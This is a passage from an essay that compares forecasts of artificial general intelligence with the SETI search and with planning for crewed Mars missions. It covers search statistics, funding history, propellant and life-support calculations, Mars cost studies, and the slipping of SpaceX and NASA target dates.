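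The most promising candidate came from Breakthrough Listen, the largest search program. Its researchers found a drifting narrowband signal in observations of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, that passed every filter they had at the time. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports that the team later found similar signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that people had produced them all. Another team scanned the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS and picked up nearly 74 million signals, according to AP's *Radio scans find no alien tech from the latest interstellar comet* (2026). Filtering left about 200, which the team traced to equipment on Earth or in Earth orbit.

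Shostak's forecast of search power has held up better than his forecast of what the search would find. Breakthrough Listen has made over 1.2 million usable pointings with MeerKAT since mid-2022, each about five minutes long, adding about 29,000 new stars a month. The number of observations rose fivefold from the first year to the second but only 13 percent from the second to the third. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) argues that the best targets are some 200,000 old, Sun-like stars within about 650 light-years, and that published surveys of a million or more stars include very few of them.

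The number of stars searched is only one measure of how much searching astronomers have done. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) also included frequency, signal strength, bandwidth and how often a signal repeats. They estimated that the searches up to then had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the possibilities, which is like looking for fish in 8,000 liters of the world's oceans. The total searched would have to double 57 times to cover the rest, which would take 86 years at one doubling every 18 months.

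Such fractions depend heavily on which possibilities researchers include. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) cites an earlier estimate that varied by a factor of 30 million depending on how long a transmitter lasts, though every version is tiny. The silence so far is evidence against common, powerful beacons that are always on, but only weak evidence about anything fainter or rarer. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, points out that if incomplete searching explains the silence, signals may already have reached Earth unnoticed.

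### Who has paid

SETI has never had much money. Congress canceled NASA's search program in 1993. Between 1994 and 2024, NASA gave 11 grants for this kind of work, totaling about $5.6 million adjusted for inflation, or 0.0007 percent of its budget.

Private donors paid for most of the rest. Paul Allen, who later disputed Kurzweil's forecast, helped fund the Allen Telescope Array. The SETI Institute planned 350 dishes but had money for only 42, and the array shut down for several months in 2011 when funds ran out. A bequest from Franklin Antonio, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm, now covers much of the array's cost. A foundation backed by the investor Yuri Milner committed $100 million over ten years to Breakthrough Listen, which began in 2015. By comparison, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $100 million an hour on buildings and equipment in the third quarter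 of 2026.

SETI is therefore a better example of a forecast that relied on money its supporters didn't have than of a fantasy that attracts huge sums. The plans for the Allen array assumed more than eight times as many dishes as anyone paid for.

### How far the comparison with AGI holds

In 2009, Shostak used the same Moore's law curve to predict that a desktop computer would match the power of a human brain by 2020, and added that it might be able to think if "the software guys can keep up". He could extrapolate computing power in both forecasts, but not the number of transmitters in the SETI forecast or the software in the AI one.

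Fast growth also makes both forecasts look safer than they are, because even a huge underestimate of the compute AGI needs seems to delay it by only a few years. This assumes that some amount would be enough. If today's methods can't reach general intelligence at any scale, more compute alone won't produce it, just as a more powerful search won't find transmitters that don't exist.

The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, and SETI has an example of a sort too. The team that scanned 3I/ATLAS noted that the Voyager probes will one day drift through other star systems, and called this "a proof by existence" of interstellar technology. AI developers want to build one general intelligence, so it matters a great deal to them that one can exist. But SETI researchers need to know how many other civilizations there are, and the existence of humans is very little evidence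 of that, because anyone who asks the question must belong to a civilization.

AI also makes measurable progress, even if nobody knows how much further it has to go. Searching half the Galaxy would not give a SETI program a partial detection. Breakthrough Listen's equipment has helped astronomers study fast radio bursts and discover a pulsar. This is useful science, but it brings a detection no closer.

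AI researchers can also look for a better method when theirs falls short. SETI researchers can learn to recognize more kinds of signals, but they can't increase the number of civilizations. This difference is important for the broad scaling claim.

In other respects, SETI is the better-defined project. A confirmed signal would show that the search had succeeded, while experts could argue for years about whether a particular system is AGI. SETI researchers can also use the detection formula to work out how much a failed search should change their minds, and AGI forecasters have no comparable formula.

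Even so, researchers can find it hard to give up a premise. Shostak wrote in 2009 that finding nothing within a generation would mean "something very fundamentally wrong with our assumptions". In *When Does SETI Throw in the Towel?*, he said that if searches had found nothing by the second half of the century, he would rethink the strategy before concluding that nobody was there. That is reasonable when so much remains unsearched, but it would allow the search to continue indefinitely. AGI forecasters who replace each missed date with a later one also risk continuing indefinitely.

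The comparison with SETI is a strong objection to predicting a date for AGI from the growth of compute alone, but a weak one to the claim that AI is getting closer to general intelligence. That claim rests on test results, and SETI has never had results of that kind.

### Searching without a promise

SETI can be worth doing without a forecast that it will succeed, but judging whether it justifies its cost takes some idea of the odds. Cocconi and Morrison wrote in 1959 that they couldn't estimate the chance of success, but that it was zero if nobody looked. Suppose a search costs $10 million a year, Breakthrough Listen's average, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a detection each year. It is worth the money to a society that values the discovery at more than $100 billion. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the discovery would have to be worth more than $100 trillion.

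A failed search can also be useful. When physicists first tried to detect neutrinos from the Sun, their experiment was so insensitive that it could show only that the number of neutrinos was below a very high limit. Wright and colleagues recall that a reviewer compared this to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon and concluding that it was more than eight feet away. More sensitive experiments later found the neutrinos. Unlike SETI researchers, however, the physicists had a theory that predicted roughly how many to expect.

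Critics such as Cordova consider passive listening a waste of resources but suggest that searches could share telescopes with other research. Breakthrough Listen now largely does this, analyzing data from telescopes while other astronomers use them. Shuch said he would not invest in a promise of contact by a particular date, but would gladly pay for the Allen array because of the technology and knowledge it would produce.

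A project with a small chance of success may be worth $10 million a year, but to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars, AI companies need either much better odds of reaching AGI or customers who will pay for what the models can already do.

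## Crewed Mars missions: known physics, uncertain commitment

In 2020 William Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, compared AGI with a crewed mission to Mars and found Mars much easier to argue about. People had already walked on the Moon, lived in orbit for up to a year and landed robots on Mars, and engineers could compare that experience with what a crewed mission would need. Benzon saw nothing similar for machine intelligence. Translation programs were impressive, but nobody would have trusted one with a legal document, and no evaluation showed in detail what the programs lacked. Arguments about AGI therefore seemed to him closer to science fiction than to a feasibility study.

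Engineers have studied the feasibility of Mars missions for decades. They can calculate some requirements quite precisely, but predictions of when people will go have been much less reliable.

### Propellant and launch dates

The rocket equation used to calculate the fuel for Apollo's trip to the Moon, Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁), also applies to Mars. Leaving low Earth orbit for Mars takes a change in speed, Δv, of about 3.6 kilometers per second. A good methane engine has an exhaust speed, u, of about 3.7 kilometers per second. SpaceX uses this kind of engine in Starship, the reusable rocket it is developing for trips to the Moon and Mars. The ship's mass before the engines fire, m₀, divided by its mass afterward, m₁, is then e^(3.6/3.7), or about 2.65, so propellant has to make up 62 percent of the ship's mass before departure.

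Suppose a ship weighs 250 tonnes, including cargo and landing propellant. To leave Earth orbit, it must burn about 410 tonnes of additional propellant, which would take five flights by a tanker that carries 100 tonnes. A faster trip that needs a Δv of 4.5 km/s would take about 590 tonnes, or six flights.

Launch dates are just as predictable. Earth orbits the Sun in one year and Mars in 1.88, so the two planets return to the same relative position every 1/(1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years. A crew that misses one launch window has to wait about 26 months for the next. John Aaron, a NASA engineer quoted on the website Idle Words, said that with chemical rockets "there's a certain way you're going to go to Mars".

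### Landing, staying alive and coming home

The equation leaves out most of what could kill the crew. Mars's atmosphere is about 1 percent as dense as Earth's, thick enough to heat an arriving spacecraft but too thin to stop a heavy one. The heaviest rovers landed there weigh about a tonne, and Starship would weigh more than 100 times as much. ARY News' *SpaceX Mission Mars targets late 2026 for first uncrewed Starship landing* (2026) describes the precise landing of a ship that size as an unsolved problem.

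Life support has to work for about three years without deliveries from Earth. Linck, Crane and colleagues (2019) at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American research center, judged in *Evaluation of a Human Mission to Mars by 2033* that a system reliable enough for the trip was still in early development.

Testing such a system is slow. Suppose the chance of a fatal breakdown during 1,000 days must be below 1 percent, which allows one breakdown in about 100,000 days. To be 95 percent sure of meeting that standard from testing alone, engineers would need about 300,000 days without a breakdown. That would take more than 800 years with one system, or about eight years with 100 at once. In practice, they would rely on spare parts, repairs and tests of components, and would accept more uncertainty.

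The danger from radiation is also poorly known. Maciej Cegłowski's *Why Not Mars* (Idle Words, 2023) cites an estimate that a 40-year-old woman would have a 3 to 21 percent risk of eventually dying from radiation received on a 940-day mission. The range is wide because researchers have little data on the heavy, fast-moving particles found in deep space. They also don't know whether Martian gravity, 38 percent of Earth's, is strong enough to prevent the harm that weightlessness does to the body. Benzon's claim that people knew "quite a bit" about the mission's biological requirements is the weakest part of the framework.

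Returning from the Martian surface straight to Earth takes a Δv of about 6 kilometers per second. By the rocket equation, each tonne that returns needs about 4.1 tonnes of propellant, so a 150-tonne ship would need more than 600 tonnes. If the crew brought this propellant from Earth, each returning tonne would require more than 13 tonnes in Earth orbit at the start, not counting the propellant for landing. SpaceX therefore wants to make propellant on Mars from ice and carbon dioxide, which nobody has done at anything like this scale.

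### Two studies of cost and time

On July 20, 1989, President George H. W. Bush proposed a permanent return to the Moon and then a journey to Mars. NASA's *Report of the 90-Day Study on Human Exploration* (1989) estimated that this would cost between $471 billion and $541 billion through 2025 in 1991 dollars, or more than $1 trillion in today's money. Mars accounted for about $235 billion in both the cheaper and the more expensive plan. NASA based the figures on what earlier programs had cost, did not assume that new technology would make anything cheaper, and included reserves of about 55 percent.

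NASA's plan would have required doubling its annual budget to $30 billion and keeping it there for 25 years. At the meeting where NASA presented the plan to White House advisers, Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory claimed that inflatable spacecraft could get people to Mars in less than ten years for less than $10 billion. The same physics applied to both plans, but NASA's estimate for Mars was more than 20 times as high. Congress resisted paying even the modest sums needed to start, and the initiative ended without sending anyone to the Moon or Mars.

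In the 2019 study, Linck and colleagues examined a smaller goal, a crewed flight that would orbit Mars without landing. Congress had asked for an independent assessment of whether NASA could launch a crewed mission to Mars by 2033. The study estimated the flight's total cost at $121 billion in 2017 dollars, including $34 billion that NASA had already spent on its rocket and crew capsule. All of NASA's human spaceflight from 2019 to 2037, including Moon landings and the space station, would cost about $184 billion. A flat budget would provide $193 billion over the same period, making the total affordable, although money would have been tight in some years.

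Linck and colleagues concluded that NASA couldn't realistically launch a crewed mission to Mars in 2033 "even without budget constraints", because testing would take too long. To launch that year, NASA would have had to start the final design of the ship by the end of 2022. Several technologies had to be ready before then, including long-term storage of very cold propellant and its transfer between spacecraft. Some of these might take five years to develop and test, so work that began in 2019 might not have finished until 2024. The earliest realistic departure was 2037, or 2039 if anything went badly wrong, and the first landing mission could leave in 2041.

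This conclusion applies to NASA's plans at the time and to its usual standards. Linck and colleagues found that 2033 was still out of reach even if work on the ship started earlier and NASA flew more than one crew a year. They did not rule out a 2033 mission with a very different design, or one by an agency willing to skip tests and accept a much greater chance of losing the crew. Extra money might have helped if NASA had received it ten years earlier, when there was still time for the tests. The plan is now out of date because NASA has shelved the lunar space station where astronauts were supposed to prepare the ship.

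### SpaceX's target dates

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with the guiding goal of settling Mars, and has announced many dates for getting there. news.at's *Musk will mit SpaceX künftig Fokus auf den Mond legen* and TRT World's *Mission impossible* (2025) list the earlier dates. The Russian technology site iXBT and Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) report the latest.

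| When Musk spoke | Target |
|---|---|
| 2011 | People fly to Mars in 10 years at best, 15 to 20 at worst |
| 2016 | Cargo flight in 2022, crew in 2024 |
| 2022 | Crew in 2029 at the earliest |
| May 2025 | Uncrewed flight by the end of 2026, with a 50 percent chance |
| July 2026 | People land in five to seven years |
| December 2026 | Uncrewed landing in five to six years |

Between May 2025 and December 2026, the target date for the uncrewed flight slipped by more than four years. The December statement conflicts with the one from July. If the first uncrewed ship lands in 2031 or 2032 and a crew waits at least until the next launch window, people are very unlikely to arrive before about 2034.

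SpaceX has changed its priorities as well as its dates. In early 2025 Musk called the Moon "a distraction". In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first, as Wattles and Liu (2026) report in *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead*. He expected this to take less than ten years, and a city on Mars to take more than 20. One reason he gave was that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days, so engineers can learn from each flight much sooner.

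Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, 2026. It released a group of Starlink internet satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety reasons (AP, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). As of October, SpaceX had not yet shown that one Starship could refuel another in orbit (Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026). A Mars mission needs tanker flights, which are impossible without this refueling. Linck and colleagues warned in 2019 that this kind of technology could take five years to develop, and more than seven have now passed.

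### NASA's plans

NASA is also putting the Moon first. In December 2025 President Trump ordered it to return astronauts to the Moon by 2028 and to start building a base there by 2030. He had earlier promised to send Americans to Mars before the end of his term. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, plans to spend about $20 billion over seven years on the Moon base, but Wattles (2026), in *NASA announces new Mars mission, reshapes goals on the moon*, found it unclear how much of that would be new money.

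NASA intends to send an uncrewed, nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars by the end of 2028. It would carry three small helicopters and test a kind of propulsion that crews might use later. Isaacman expects people to go to Mars 10 to 15 years after the next Moon landing. If that landing is in 2028, a crew would leave between 2038 and 2043, which is close to the dates in the 2019 study.

Isaacman has also said that an ambitious future in space requires "some sort of a space economy to fund it", according to PJ Media's *NASA's Jared Isaacman Wants America Back on the Moon* (2026).

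### The case against sending people

Cegłowski argues against sending people to Mars any time soon. He estimates that a landing would cost more than half a trillion dollars and could not happen before 2050. His main technical objection is that keeping a crew alive and healthy is harder than building the rockets. Researchers first have to learn how radiation and low gravity affect people over several years, and the Moon is the only practical place to do that. Engineers then have to make life support reliable, which requires testing the whole system in space because its parts interact so much. Like Linck and colleagues, Cegłowski concludes that even unlimited funding couldn't make the mission happen quickly.

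He also doubts that the trip is worth making. Robots have improved enormously since the 1960s, while life support has not, and he estimates that a robotic mission costs about a hundredth as much as a crewed one. People would also bring microbes. If these survived on Mars, scientists might never know whether any signs of life were native, so mission rules would keep the crew away from the most interesting places.

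Part of his cost comparison is unfair. He uses the 2019 study's figure of $264 billion as the price of a Mars landing, but this appears to be the study's total for all human spaceflight through 2037, adjusted for inflation. That total includes the space station and several Moon landings, and it ends before anyone lands on Mars.

Supporters of a mission reply that Starship changes the economics. The New Atlantis' *The Mars Dream Is Back* predicts that Starship will fly at least 20 times as often as NASA's Space Launch System, at about a hundredth of the cost. Cegłowski puts one launch of NASA's rocket at $4.2 billion. At a hundredth of that, a dozen Starship launches would cost about half a billion dollars.

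Cheap launches would help with life support too. A person needs roughly 5 kilograms of food, oxygen and drinking water a day, so four people need about 20 tonnes for 1,000 days. A ship that can carry 100 tonnes could take most of the supplies and several sets of spare parts, so the crew would rely less on perfect recycling. Cegłowski accepts that full recycling isn't strictly necessary, but he thinks a crew would at least have to recycle water.

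The reply answers the objection about cost if Starship becomes as cheap as its supporters expect, and it partly answers the one about life support. It doesn't answer the objections about low gravity or contamination, and extra shielding would reduce the radiation risk only somewhat. NASA's Moon base could provide some of the missing medical data, but it also makes an early trip to Mars less likely.

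Benzon linked to Cegłowski's essay the day after it appeared, in New Savanna's *Does a manned mission to Mars make sense?* (2023). The essay is a good example of the kind of argument Benzon had found missing for AGI. Critics can separately check each cost, date and risk it describes, and a new rocket or medical result would change only some of its conclusions.

### Where the comparison with AGI helps, and where it misleads

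After six years of rapid progress, AI developers still have no equivalent of a mission plan, because they don't know how far away AGI is. Benzon's comparison holds up well in that respect.

But knowing the physics has not made dates for crewed Mars missions reliable. Musk's targets have slipped repeatedly, even though he has had the rocket equation and some of the world's best engineers. Minsky's AI forecast was far too early, while several recent forecasts of AI abilities were too cautious. These misses are a reason to distrust precise predictions of AGI, but they do not show that AGI must be further away than people think.

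Critics who use Mars as an example of a goal that people only imagine and fund have the history partly wrong, because governments have never funded a crewed mission on the scale that their own studies called for. The United States could afford to send people to Mars but has not wanted to enough to pay for it. Even after inflation, the $121 billion orbital mission would have cost less than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Cegłowski's figure of half a trillion dollars is less than those four companies expect to spend this year.

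The difference comes largely from what each project can sell before it reaches its goal. A half-finished Mars program has a partly tested life-support system, which hardly anyone wants to buy. An AI company can already sell a model that writes software, even if no one knows how far the company is from AGI. That revenue helps finance the next model, so spending can keep growing without a new vote in Congress each year.

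SpaceX shows how strongly the market can shape a company. Starship's first payload in orbit was a set of Starlink satellites, which earn money, and Jones's article describes the new approach as "market-first rather than vision-first". In February 2026 SpaceX also bought Musk's AI company, xAI, and it now runs the largest known AI data center. Satellite companies need cheap launches too, so the market may well pay for a Mars rocket, but it is much less likely to pay for the three years of life support a crew would need.

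Something similar could happen in AI if general intelligence depends on research that brings in no money until it is finished. Companies would keep improving the products that sell and neglect that research. The risk is probably smaller than for Mars, because most of the abilities that today's systems lack, such as learning a job over several months or choosing a good research question, would be valuable to customers as soon as they worked. A fundamentally new design that did worse than existing models for its first ten years would be harder to finance.

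AI developers can also learn from their mistakes much faster than engineers working on Mars missions, which makes steady improvement much easier. If a landing on Mars fails, engineers have to wait about two years for another launch window, which allows only four or five attempts in a decade. An AI developer can train a small model, test it and change the method within days.

A government that decided now to send people to Mars could find out which technologies to test first and could reasonably expect preparations to take more than ten years. AI companies have already committed far more money to building artificial general intelligence, but nobody can give them a comparable schedule.
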